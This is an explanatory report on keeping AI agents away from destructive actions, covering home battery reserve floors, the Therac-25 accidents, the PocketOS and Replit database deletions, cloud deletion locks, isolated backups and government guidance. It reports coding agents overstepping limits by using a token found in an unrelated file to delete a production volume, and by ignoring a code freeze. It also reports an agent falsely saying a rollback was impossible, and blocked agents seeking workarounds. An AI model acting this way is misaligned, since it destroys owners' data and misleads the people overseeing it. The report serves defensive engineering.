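If an agent commands the battery to charge in an unheated garage at minus 10 degrees Celsius, the battery management system should block the command. Charging lithium cells in the cold can deposit metallic lithium inside them, which damages the cells and can lead to a short circuit. The system should also block requests for more current than the cells can safely deliver, and the breaker opens if the excess current reaches the cable.

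Suppose the agent commands the battery to discharge completely at seven in the evening, when electricity is expensive. The battery management system allows this until the cells reach their minimum voltage, since discharging to that point is safe for them. The current is normal, so the breaker stays closed. Only the reserve floor blocks the command. The lower layers protect the battery and the wiring, but they don't reserve any electricity for the people in the house to use later.

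If the agent can also send "set the reserve floor to zero", nothing in the table blocks that command, so the owner has to block it separately. The owner also has to block the agent's access to the installer's menu and to firmware updates for the battery management system, because either might change the voltage and temperature limits.

An agent also acts too slowly to do the work of these layers. A breaker can interrupt a short circuit in a fraction of a second. Google's controller acts every five minutes, and an agent that calls a language model over the internet needs at least a few seconds and a working connection.

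### Why protection must be independent of the controller

Chemical plants and refineries have kept their control systems separate from their protection systems for decades. Their standard, IEC 61511, covers functional safety in the process industries. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly, such as a valve closing when pressure rises too high.

IEC 61511 distinguishes the basic process control system, which runs the plant in normal operation, from the safety instrumented system, which brings the plant to a safe state when something goes wrong. The safety system has its own sensors, logic and devices that act on the plant, such as shut-off valves. Unless the control system itself meets the standard's safety requirements, the two must be separate enough that a fault in the control system can't compromise the protection. Under the standard, an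 ordinary control system can be credited with reducing risk by a factor of 10 at most. Dedicated safety functions have four grades, the lowest requiring a reduction by a factor of at least 10 and the highest by at least 10,000.

A short calculation explains the insistence on separation. Let f be how often the controller creates a dangerous state, p the chance that the protection fails when needed, and β the share of controller faults that disable the protection as well. Then:

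accidents per year = f × [β + (1 − β) × p]

Take a controller that creates a dangerous state once a year and protection that fails one time in 100.

| Shared faults (β) | Chance that protection fails (p) | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | 100 years |
| 5% | 1 in 100 | About 17 years |
| 5% | 1 in 1,000 | About 20 years |

If only 5 percent of the controller's faults also disable the protection, accidents become about six times as frequent. Making the protection ten times as reliable then hardly helps, because the shared faults cause most of the accidents. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a safety engineer would check what the two systems have in common before asking how good each one is.

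In the example house, the common element could be a sensor, a power supply, a program or an account. If the agent and the reserve floor both get the battery's charge level from Home Assistant, one wrong reading can cause the agent to discharge the battery too far and keep the floor from triggering.

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died. Computer scientists Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner later investigated the accidents and traced them partly to a decision to use software in place of hardware interlocks.

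The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target, and a turntable moved the right parts into the beam for each treatment. The danger was that the strong beam could fire with no target in its path. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software to check the machine's state.

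At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. One part of the program did not register the correction, so the machine fired the strong beam with the turntable in the position for electron treatment. The Therac-20 had the same programming error, but there it blew fuses and tripped breakers, which puzzled the staff at one hospital but didn't hurt patients, because the hardware blocked the beam.

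A different error caused the last accident, in Yakima, Washington. The program skipped a check on the position of a part whenever a counter was at zero. The counter could hold only 256 values, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. Fixing the error behind the Tyler accident would not have prevented this one, but an interlock that sensed the turntable's position could have stopped the beam in both cases. The manufacturer eventually added hardware protection that worked independently of the software.

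The accidents had other causes, including confusing error messages and a manufacturer that was slow to believe the hospitals' reports. But the comparison between the two models is unusually direct, since they shared an error and only the one without the interlocks injured anyone. It also shows why testing a controller is a poor substitute for an interlock. Testers look for errors they can imagine, while an interlock only has to detect the dangerous state, whatever caused it. This matters even more for a language model, because nobody can list its possible mistakes in advance.

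IEC 61511 doesn't apply to houses, and not every limit in a house needs a physical interlock. Protection against overheating belongs in hardware because an overheating battery can start a fire. Running out of charge is usually an inconvenience, so software may be enough to enforce a minimum charge, as long as that software is separate from the agent.

### A reserve floor in the example house

Suppose the owner replaces the small server with a more powerful one, doubling the combined draw of the server and router to 60 watts. Ignoring losses, the 600 Wh backup supply now lasts 600 ÷ 60 = 10 hours. The 10 kWh home battery powers the house's sockets during a power cut, so the backup supply keeps charging through its plug until the larger battery runs out.

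The owner tells the agent to cut the electricity bill. Electricity costs 30 cents per kWh in the evening and 10 cents after one in the morning. The agent lets the battery supply the house from five o'clock, when the house starts to use about 2 kilowatts, and plans to recharge it after one. The battery is empty by ten. On Monday, the grid fails at eleven, while the battery is still empty.

With a floor of 20 percent, the battery would have stopped discharging at 2 kWh, and the house would have bought its last hour of evening electricity from the grid.

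| | No floor | 20% floor |
|---|---|---|
| Left in the home battery when the grid fails | 0 kWh | 2 kWh |
| Time the home battery runs the server and router | None | About 33 hours |
| Time the backup supply then runs them | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| When both lose power | Tuesday, 9:00 | Wednesday, about 18:20 |

The 33-hour estimate holds only if nothing else uses the battery. If the house draws 500 watts in total, 2 kWh lasts four hours. The inverter, which converts the battery's output for household use, also uses power, and at 40 watts it would shorten the 33 hours to 20. An owner who wants the full reserve for the server and router needs a way to disconnect the other circuits automatically when the grid fails.

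The agent's plan followed the instruction and would have saved money on most nights. The floor costs the owner 2 kWh × 20 cents, or 40 cents, a day ($146 a year), because the house must buy that energy at the evening price. If the agent could change the floor, lowering it would look like an easy way to cut the bill, since the house needs the reserve only in a power cut and the instruction doesn't mention power cuts. The owner could add a prompt rule such as "always keep some charge in reserve", but the agent might decide that 3 percent counts as some.

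The agent can still propose a schedule, because a separate program can limit the damage from a bad one. Let E be the energy in the battery, F the floor, P the most power the battery may deliver and Δt the length of the next interval. While the grid is working and E is above F, the program allows:

discharge power = the smallest of (requested power, P, (E − F) ÷ Δt)

If the energy in the battery (E) is at or below the floor (F), the discharge limit is zero. With 3 kWh in the battery, a floor of 2 kWh and an interval of half an hour, the limit is (3 − 2) ÷ 0.5 = 2 kilowatts, so a request for 5 kilowatts is reduced to 2.

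Under this rule, a bad schedule mostly wastes money. Charging the 8 kWh above the floor at the evening price instead of during the cheap hours would waste $1.60, which the owner would see on the bill. Lowering the floor removes the limit on every later schedule, and the owner may not find out until the lights go off.

The agent may have a good reason to raise the floor, for example because the weather forecast predicts a storm. The program can allow this by keeping the owner's minimum separate from the agent's request:

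F = the larger of (owner's minimum, agent's request)

The agent can then ask for 60 percent before the storm and drop its request afterwards, but F never falls below the owner's 20 percent.

The Cedar policy for the house already forbids the agent to change anything about the home battery, so it needs no change. The agent writes its schedule to a file. The separate program, which runs under its own account and holds the battery's password, reads the file, applies the two formulas and sends the result. If the battery or inverter has its own reserve setting, the owner should set that to 20 percent too, so that the floor still applies if the program crashes. The agent must not have access to that setting by any other route, such as the manufacturer's app.

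The battery's charge floor has to stop applying during a power cut, or the reserve would be useless. The inverter should detect the outage from its own measurement of the grid. If it instead accepted a "grid has failed" message from Home Assistant, an agent that could send this message could drain the battery while the grid was still working. Because the inverter removes the floor automatically in an outage, the agent doesn't need permission to lower it.

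The reserve is also only as accurate as the estimate of the battery's charge. If the estimate is five percentage points too high, the battery stops discharging at 1.5 kWh when the display reads 20 percent, and the server and router lose about eight of their 33 hours. The estimate depends on a setting for the battery's total capacity, so that setting belongs in the protected set too.

The most likely way to lose the reserve is through equipment the agent is allowed to control. The Cedar policy lets it set the heating. If the house has electric heaters and the agent turns them up during the power cut, a 2 kW load uses up the 2 kWh reserve in an hour. Every command is allowed, and the battery's minimum charge no longer applies during the cut. This is another case of indirect reach. The owner can prevent it by putting the heaters on a circuit the battery doesn't supply, or by having the inverter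 disconnect them when the grid fails. Turning off the main switch and watching what keeps running can reveal such problems.

### Proposals for the electricity sector

Power companies face these questions at a much larger scale in their operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that control physical processes. Governments have also begun to issue advice on AI in OT. North American operators already follow NERC CIP, the mandatory security standards for the bulk electric system, which includes large power stations and high-voltage lines. Rana, in *AI governance and OT security for critical infrastructure*, argues that no mandatory standard yet covers four problems specific to AI: the integrity of the model, attacks designed to mislead it, gradual changes in its behaviour, and its influence on human operators.

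The last of these matters even when an AI system has no direct control over equipment. If operators approve its recommendations out of habit, it effectively controls the equipment, and a rule that confines it to advice gives little protection. A limit enforced at the equipment applies whether a command comes from the AI or from an operator who trusted it too much.

In response, Rana proposes the Adaptive AI Governance Framework for the Electric Sector (AAIGF-E), published as a preprint in April 2026. It contains 111 controls in 11 areas of risk and links them to NERC CIP and four other frameworks. Rana presents it as an addition to NERC CIP, so a company would keep its existing protections and add checks on the AI. In a second preprint, published in May, Rana compares the controls with NERC CIP one by one to find the gaps.

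This is a proposal by one specialist, who also offers advice to companies that might adopt it. A mapping of controls can show that existing rules omit a subject, but it can't show that adding 111 controls would prevent accidents. Testing that would require trials in which operators used the framework and recorded which dangerous commands or recommendations it caught, as Malik and colleagues did for their access checks at the cloud provider.

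A larger effort to collect such evidence, *SAFERai*, began in 2026. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, leads the project, which is meant to produce a risk framework, evidence templates and open-source assessment tools before companies put AI into their operations. It sorts uses of AI by their possible consequences, the system's autonomy and its operating conditions. A program that drafts maintenance reports would therefore need far less evidence than one that opens a circuit breaker.

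According to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*, the framework will describe how AI systems fail and the guardrails for each level of autonomy. Both the supplier of an AI system and the company that installs it will have to document its risks. More than 25 organisations have joined as founding members, including power companies, Microsoft, NVIDIA and NERC, which is responsible for the mandatory standards. Because NERC is involved, some of the results could eventually become binding rules, but the tools come first, and neither EPRI nor T&D World has reported any tests of them.

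## Backups and credentials: the PocketOS database deletion

Backups serve much the same purpose as the reserve in the home battery. People need them only after something fails, and they are useless if the agent that causes the failure can delete them too. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small American company whose software helps car rental firms manage their bookings. This was the live database that held customers' records, and the recent backups disappeared with it.

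### The deletion and the recovery

The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, says the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that some login details didn't match. By his account, it then went through these steps:

1. It decided, without asking, to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
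2. It looked for an API token, a secret string that authorises requests to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes.
3. It sent Railway a single web request, "volumeDelete", with the volume's ID. Railway asked for no confirmation.
4. The volume held the production data. It and its backups were gone in nine seconds.

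The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it, but the next morning rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. He spent that Saturday helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), which reproduces Crane's announcement of 27 April. The damage was therefore limited to a few days of disruption, though for most of that time nobody could tell Crane whether the data still existed.

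When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle it was given. A model writes such a confession after the event, so it isn't a record of why the model acted. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution for this reason. The confession is also too harsh, because the rule it quotes against destructive commands covers git, a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a volume isn't a git command. The agent's prompt did include a more general rule against guessing.

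### Where the accounts differ

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been restricted. Crane says Railway tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token effectively had administrator access. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the broadest scope, access to the whole account. He concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice of scope obvious.

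Railway's *Public API* page supports part of each version of events. A token can cover an account, a workspace (a team's shared projects) or a single environment of one project, but the page lists no way to limit a token to particular operations. Only OAuth, a login method for outside applications, has permissions that the user approves one by one. If Crane's domains belonged to the production site, even the narrowest token for managing them would have needed access to production and could probably have deleted the volume.

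They also disagree about the backups. Crane says Railway kept them inside the volume, so deleting the volume deleted them too. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made them look unavailable on the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer. He doesn't say which copy Railway used for the recovery.

Other customers had reason to doubt that any copy would survive. Eleven days earlier, a customer with two conflicting volumes had deleted the wrong one with the same request. In antjanlaban's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), the customer asks for any copy from Railway's own infrastructure, and an employee answers that the deletion is immediate and permanent. Railway's *Backups* still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Off-site disaster copies may well exist, but a company can't rely on a copy that it can't see or restore itself.

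### Four causes and the lockouts that fit them

The loss needed four things to go wrong, and a lockout at any of these points could have prevented it.

| Cause | What would have prevented the loss | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chose to delete a volume | An operating system account that can't read the token's file | Another prompt rule; read-only mounts, which leave the token readable |
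| The token could delete volumes | A token without the right to delete | A token for the production environment with every operation allowed |
| The deletion took effect at once | A delay during which people can undo it | A confirmation that the agent can give itself |
| The same request removed the backups | A copy under an account that the token can't reach | More frequent backups of the same volume |

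Crane quotes Cursor's documentation, which describes guardrails that can stop commands that might destroy a production environment. He doesn't say which of these he had switched on, or whether the agent needed approval to run commands. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, so it is unclear why the harness let the request through. A proxy that refused all connections to Railway would also have stopped the request, but an agent working on a staging system at Railway may need that connection.

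A reply in mariocodesforfun's *API token read only access* describes a partial remedy that Railway's customers had. A token should inherit the rights of the person who creates it, so the owner can invite a second user with a limited role and create the agent's token from that user's account. This works only for account tokens. A workspace token reaches everything in the workspace, and Railway's *Access groups* notes that restricting people's access to projects doesn't change this.

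Before the incident, Railway's dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API did not. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* said at the time that an API deletion request would permanently delete the volume and all its data. After the incident, Railway added the same delay to the API, as announced in its *Changelog #0288* (2026). Abdelwahab says the company now delays the deletion of backups too.

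With the delay, PocketOS would still have had an outage, but Crane, who contacted Railway within ten minutes, could have undone the deletion himself. A company that doesn't work weekends could miss the 48-hour window. If an agent deletes a volume at five on a Friday afternoon, the window closes at five on Sunday, before staff return.

The delay covers only volume deletion. In muckenhammer-create's *Production Data Loss* (2026), a customer who had replaced a volume in May asked for help and was told that a deleted volume stays recoverable for 48 hours, but a wiped one has "no path forward". An agent with the database password can also empty every table without deleting the volume.

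Crane wants deletions to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete. A code sent to a person's phone would qualify if the agent can't read the phone's messages, but typing the volume's name wouldn't, because an agent can read the name and type it. For Railway's command-line program, *railway volume* lists one option that skips the confirmation when someone deletes a volume and another that supplies a two-factor code.

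The same program refuses to delete individual files in a volume when an AI agent runs the command. This is a useful check against slips, but the page describes no such refusal for uploading a file over an existing one, which can also destroy the existing file's contents. The check runs in a program on the user's machine, so it doesn't apply to an agent that logs in to the service over SSH or sends its own request as the agent at PocketOS did.

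### Cloud locks and who can lift them

Large cloud providers offer stronger protection than PocketOS had. How well it works against an agent depends mostly on who can switch it off, because an agent with that person's credentials can switch it off too.

**Organisation-wide denials.** A company can divide its systems at Amazon Web Services (AWS) into several accounts and place them under one organisation. An administrator of the organisation then attaches a "service control policy" to the production account:

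```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Sid": "KeepProductionData",
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": [
      "rds:DeleteDBInstance",
      "rds:DeleteDBSnapshot",
      "ec2:DeleteVolume"
    ],
    "Resource": "*"
  }]
}
```

AWS checks each deletion request against both this policy and the sender's permissions, and a denial in the policy overrides those permissions. AWS therefore refuses even the production account's administrator. Only the organisation's management account, or someone it has delegated the job to, can change the policy. The agent must therefore never run in the management account, which these policies don't restrict. The drawback is that engineers who want to retire an old database have to ask someone else.

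The example still leaves the automatic backups open to deletion. Amazon's database service deletes them if someone sets their retention period to zero, and that request counts as a modification. The company would have to deny the right to modify the database as well, or keep its backups elsewhere.

Railway has a smaller version of this mechanism, called Guardrails, which lets a workspace's administrators disable actions for other members. When Abdelwahab wrote, it had two policies, one on public web addresses and one on public network connections, and neither covered deletion.

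**Resource locks.** On Azure, an administrator can put a "cannot delete" lock on a resource or a group of resources, and everything in the group inherits it. Azure then refuses every request to delete a locked resource until someone removes the lock. This stops an agent with the Contributor role, which can create and delete most resources but can't remove the lock. An agent with the Owner role can remove the lock and then delete the resource.

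**Deletion protection** is a setting on the database itself. Amazon's database service refuses to delete a database while the setting is on, but anyone with permission to modify the database can turn the setting off and try again. The setting would stop a single mistaken request. It might not stop an agent that has decided to delete the database, since the agent can learn from the refusal which setting to turn off. The blocked agents in Davidovich and colleagues' tests looked for workarounds.

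**Minimum retention** protects backups from early deletion. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes vaults whose creator can set a minimum retention period for their backups. AWS has a strict form called compliance mode. The administrator sets the period and has at least three days to change their mind. After that, no user, including the account's owner, can delete a backup early. The company must pay for the storage until the period ends, even if it set the period by mistake.

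| Mechanism | Who can lift it | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation-wide denial (AWS) | Administrators of the organisation | Any operation that the policy doesn't name |
| Resource lock (Azure) | Owners and others with rights over locks | Deleting the data inside a database |
| Deletion protection (Amazon's databases) | Anyone who may modify the database | Deleting the data inside it |
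| Delayed deletion (Railway) | Nobody needs to; it ends after 48 hours | Wiping a volume, or a deletion that nobody notices in time |
| Minimum retention (AWS compliance mode) | Nobody, once the cooling-off period ends | Bad data that the backup job copies faithfully |
| Backups under a separate account | Administrators of that account | An attack or mistake that uses that account's credentials |

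The token at PocketOS had all of its creator's rights across the whole account. A lock that the creator could remove would have blocked the agent's single deletion request, but the agent could have used the same token to remove the lock and try again. If it had persisted, only protections that required someone else's credentials, or that no credentials could remove, would have stopped it.

### Backups that the agent can't delete

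Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* describes three kinds of backup for PostgreSQL, a common database program. Volume backups are snapshots that Railway takes daily, weekly or monthly. Point-in-time recovery records every change, so the owner can restore the database to any moment in about the last four weeks. A dump is a file of the database's contents that the owner can store anywhere.

Each kind of backup suits a different mistake. If an agent empties a table at 14:05, point-in-time recovery can restore the database as it stood at 14:04, while restoring a daily snapshot may lose most of a day's data. If the agent deletes the volume, the guide says that only off-site dumps survive. Railway's *Point in time recovery* says that switching the feature off for a database on a single server prepares a change that also deletes the recovery archive. Someone has to review and apply that change,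 so an agent that can switch the feature off must not also be able to apply the change.

The guide suggests a small program that dumps the database every night and uploads the copy to a storage bucket. But its instructions put the bucket in the same project as the database and store the bucket's keys in that project's settings. A token for the whole account can reach both the database and the bucket, so an agent like the one at PocketOS could delete the database and then the dumps. The guide also mentions storage outside Railway, which is safer. The keys would still be in the project, though, and they would need permission to delete if the program also clears out old dumps.

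An owner can avoid this by reversing the direction of the copy:

1. Open an account with another provider, and keep its password and keys off every machine that the agent uses.
2. Create a database user that can only read.
3. Run a job in the new account that logs in as that user each night and saves a dump.
4. Set a minimum retention period of, say, 30 days on the saved dumps.

The production system now holds no key to the backups, so an agent that searches every file there won't find one. If the backup job runs at three every morning, a deletion on a Friday afternoon loses less than a day of bookings. With the backup Crane could reach, PocketOS was missing three months of bookings until Railway recovered them. The retention period also helps if an agent corrupts some records and nobody notices for a week, because the older dumps are still there.

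Railway's guide recommends restoring a dump to a scratch database on a schedule, and recording how long the restore took and how old the dump was. From those two numbers, the owner can work out how long an outage would last and how much data would be lost. The agent can do most of this work on a copy, without the backup account's keys.

The example house needs the same separation on a smaller scale. HA-MCP lets an agent manage Home Assistant's backups, so the agent can reach a backup stored only on the server, but not a copy on an unplugged drive in a drawer.

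### The Replit deletion of July 2025

An earlier case shows why people should control the recovery as well as the backups. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, an online programming service. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to touch anything. According to Vanlightly's *Remediation*, the agent deleted his production database anyway, then told him a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried the rollback, and it restored his data.

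The code freeze was only a prompt rule. The false advice could have done more damage than the deletion, because if Lemkin had believed it, he might have started again from nothing and left a working backup unused. At PocketOS, Crane could at least ask the hosting company instead of relying on the agent's word.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of development and production databases, and a mode in which the agent can discuss and plan but not change anything. The separation deals with the cause better than a stricter instruction would. If an agent works on a development database and has no credentials for the live one, customers' data can stay intact even when the agent ignores a code freeze.

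Separating environments fails if credentials work across them, as they did at PocketOS, which already had a distinct staging environment. Models have also continued to confuse production with test environments over several generations. A Russian news report from July, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), describes Claude Opus 5 making this mistake and destroying a production database. Backups restored only part of the data.

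### Was this ordinary poor access management?

Many readers of Crane's post said PocketOS had allowed the agent too much access. Crane replied, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, "Didn't give it access, it found it." The critics have a strong case. Long before AI agents existed, security engineers warned against keeping broad, long-lived tokens in plain files, and database administrators warned against storing backups with the original data. The principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975, would have ruled out the token. In a post that mentions no agent, antjanlaban describes destroying a production volume with the same request because they picked the wrong one of two volumes.

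That post also weakens Railway's argument that a human hesitates before a bad command while an agent calls the next tool. People in a hurry to fix a broken service also run bad commands without hesitating. A delay before the deletion, or a backup under a separate account, would have protected antjanlaban as well as Crane.

The nine seconds matter less than the headlines suggest, because Railway's API deleted volumes immediately no matter who sent the request. A person would have had no more time to take it back. Speed matters more before and after the request. An agent can go from an error message to a deletion faster than a supervisor can read along, so watching the screen is poor protection. It can also make several more changes before anyone notices the first.

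The agent's initiative makes a larger difference. An ordinary deployment script stops at a login error because nobody wrote a step to search the disk for another token. A human colleague might search, but would probably wonder why a token for web domains should be used to fix a problem in staging. Crane's token was fairly safe in its obscure file as long as nobody had a reason to open it. Once an agent can read the file, the owner has to assume that the agent may use any token in it for anything that token allows.

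Crane and his critics are describing the same fact. He never gave the agent the token, but he ran the agent under an account that could read it, which has much the same effect when an agent looks for ways around obstacles. Before starting an agent, an owner can check for this by logging in under the agent's account and searching for tokens, passwords and SSH keys. The agent could use any credential found this way to do everything the credential allows, including on machines and services not mentioned in its task.

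## What governments advise and require

In May 2026, the month after an AI agent deleted PocketOS's database, security agencies from five countries advised organisations never to give such agents broad access to critical systems. Several of these agencies had published advice on AI in power stations, waterworks and factories five months earlier. Neither document is binding. The few laws and bills on the subject mostly require that people can stop an AI system and do much less to limit what it can access.

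### AI in operational technology

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the earlier document, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), with its Australian counterpart and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The document covers machine learning, language models and agents in operational technology (OT).

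The agencies sort uses of AI with the Purdue model, which engineers use to arrange an industrial site's computers by their distance from the physical process.

| Level | Equipment | Typical or possible use of AI | Example in a waterworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Their readings help to train models | A pressure sensor |
| 1 | Controllers that each run one process | Small predictive models that spot anomalies, balance loads or keep a safe state | The controller that keeps a tank full |
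| 2 | Software and screens for supervising a process | Models that notice early signs of a fault and alert operators | The control-room display for a pumping station |
| 3 | Systems that supervise a whole site | Models that predict maintenance needs or advise operators | A database of past pressure readings |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve office work or analyse exported data | An agent that drafts the repair schedule |

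Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. This describes common practice and doesn't prohibit connecting a language model to a pump. The agencies come closer to a prohibition when discussing reliability, writing that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". Their reason is that a model can invent a plausible but false answer. They also note that developers usually build randomness into language models, so the same readings can produce different responses.

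"Safety" here means functional safety. Deciding whether to close a valve when the pressure rises too high is a safety decision, but choosing which of two pumps to run overnight probably isn't, provided an independent protection system limits the pressure. The sentence therefore doesn't rule out language models in routine control, which the agencies address in separate advice.

CISA and its partners prefer to have a program inside the OT network send data out, rather than let an AI agent log in to fetch it. Suppose the waterworks wants an agent to predict pump failures. Giving the agent a login to the database at level 3 would be easy, but anyone who took over the agent would then have a way into the OT network. If a program inside the network sends the readings out instead, the agent works on a copy and the firewall refuses every connection that starts outside.

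They recommend one-way transfer for data that must reach the business network. Some one-way links have only a transmitter on the OT side and only a receiver on the business side, so no software fault can send a command back. A separate backup account, which would have protected PocketOS, works on the same principle.

An agent kept outside the control system can't adjust anything, so the waterworks loses any savings that active control would have brought. A bad recommendation can still affect the pumps if an operator follows it. The agencies therefore want staff trained to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses.

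They illustrate the possible gains with an invented company that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. It aims to cut downtime by 25 percent and maintenance costs by 15 percent. In a related example, the maintenance system can only read OT data and make recommendations. The figures are targets, not results, but the examples show that some of AI's value in a plant doesn't require control of the equipment.

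When an AI system only gives advice, operators can put its recommendations through their existing process for approving changes. The agencies urge more caution with systems that control equipment directly, because a problem can grow before anyone notices it. They recommend limiting how much these systems control without a person in the loop.

Read strictly, this guidance would rule out much of what Google's cooling controller does. The controller acts every five minutes, so an operator who had to approve every action would get 288 requests a day and would soon stop reading them. But the agencies also suggest involving a person at particular points, such as when a value crosses a safety threshold or a second sensor gives a different reading. The operator could then leave routine adjustments to the controller and review the unusual ones.

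Operators should decide in advance when a plant will return to ordinary automation or manual control, for example when the AI's performance falls below a set level. They should also plan how to bypass or replace the AI system. Google's cooling controller has such a fallback.

A fallback to manual control works only if people can still operate the plant, and the agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose that skill. They also recommend an inventory of every AI component and everything that depends on one. Compiling it is difficult because some industrial devices come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection. A waterworks that keeps its agent away from a pump controller could later buy a replacement controller with its own AI. The agencies advise buyers to ask suppliers for details of such features and for the ability to disable them.

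### Advice on agents

The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners applies mainly to agents built on language models. It warns against broad access and recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive material.

In one of its scenarios, a company lets an agent install security updates and gives it permission to write almost anywhere in the file system. A malicious employee asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both because its permissions allow it. Installing updates doesn't require write access to the firewall logs, so narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion without hindering the updates. The agencies recommend keeping agents in isolated environments where they can't write to logs, and holding any request to delete a log until a person reviews it.

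In another scenario, a company gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finances, email and contracts, and never reviews those permissions again. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and, through the agent, can change contracts and approve payments. These actions appear in the records as a trusted agent's normal work. This is another case of indirect reach, because the tool looked low-risk only as long as nobody considered what the agent could do with the tool's output.

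**Constraints an agent can't override.** The guidance recommends deny lists, safety rules in the programming interfaces that agents call, and constraints that agents can't override. These constraints are lockouts if something outside the model enforces them. The guidance also recommends explicit "do-not-do" rules and a second agent that checks new tasks against policy. However, a do-not-do rule in the agent's instructions is only a prompt rule, and text that misleads the first agent may also mislead the second.

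The agencies recommend several layers of protection but don't rank the measures. An organisation could therefore follow one recommendation by writing a page of prohibitions into its agent's prompt, yet leave every resource within the agent's reach. A company that can do only part of the work should start with the permissions on the agent's account and the rules in the system that receives its requests.

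Agents should not be able to modify their own privileges. They should also not delegate tasks without approval, unless the delegation has an expiry time and leaves a record of who granted what. An agent that can't widen its own rights might otherwise start a second agent with wider ones. With a one-hour expiry time, a delegated permission to read the router's status ends even if everyone has forgotten about it.

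The agencies also want identity and permission checked again for each request. In one of their scenarios, an agent keeps relying on approvals it received at start-up, and an attacker uses them to reach customers' accounts. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted remembered approvals for the same reason.

**Actions that need approval.** The people who design or run the system should decide which actions need human approval, so that the agent can't decide for itself that a deletion is too minor to mention. The guidance gives three examples where a mistake would be serious. Each has a counterpart in the example house, but approval isn't always the best setting there.

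| Action that should need approval | Counterpart in the example house | Setting that fits the house |
|---|---|---|
| Resetting a system | Restarting the server or the router | "Never", since the owner seldom needs it and can do it by hand |
| Sending data out of the network | Uploading a file to an unfamiliar website | An allowlist of sites the agent needs, with "ask first" for the rest |
| Deleting critical records | Deleting a backup or a log | "Never", with old copies expiring on a timer that the agent can't change |

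Requiring approval for all outgoing data would make the house's agent useless, because it has to contact its language model over the internet before every step. Requiring approval is too weak a safeguard for restarts and backups, because an agent can keep asking.

The agencies suggest that several agents approve decisions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Agents that run the same model and read the same email containing malicious instructions are likely to make the same mistake, so their agreement adds little protection.

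The guidance sets out approvals for dangerous actions even though it restricts agents to low-risk tasks, because an ordinary task can contain a dangerous step, such as the restart at the end of a software update. It also calls for controls that keep an agent from drifting from its approved tasks into riskier ones.

It also recommends a gradual start, in which an agent gets more access and independence as it proves reliable. This is sensible for lights and heating, and it resembles the shadow mode planned for data-centre cooling. The danger is that people will treat each successful month as a reason to grant another permission, even though a good record with lights is no evidence that the agent will handle routers safely. An organisation therefore needs to decide which resources stay locked before it widens the agent's access.

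### What counts as critical

Neither document creates a legal duty. CISA and its partners say that following their advice is voluntary. A customer or an insurer could still write parts of it into a contract.

Both documents also rely on the word "critical" without giving a test for it. The advice on OT is to involve humans in critical operations and for the organisation to keep control of critical functions. The advice on agents is to avoid giving them broad access to critical systems and to require approval before an agent deletes critical records. A power company will easily recognise its turbine controls as critical, but it may be less sure about its DNS servers, although Facebook's outage showed how much can depend on them.

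The Australian Signals Directorate comes closest to offering a test. It recommends classifying agents' actions by their likely impact, their probability and whether people can reverse them. This works well for deleting a database but less well for the backup plug in the example house, which would get a low rating unless someone had already traced what it powers.

### Binding law: the European Union and Montana

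The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties. It classes an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from an existing EU directive, which covers facilities, networks and systems needed for essential services.

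Under the 2024 text, a safety component either performs a safety function or would endanger people or property if it failed. The Act's introductory notes give as examples a system that monitors water pressure and one that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Software used only for cybersecurity doesn't count.

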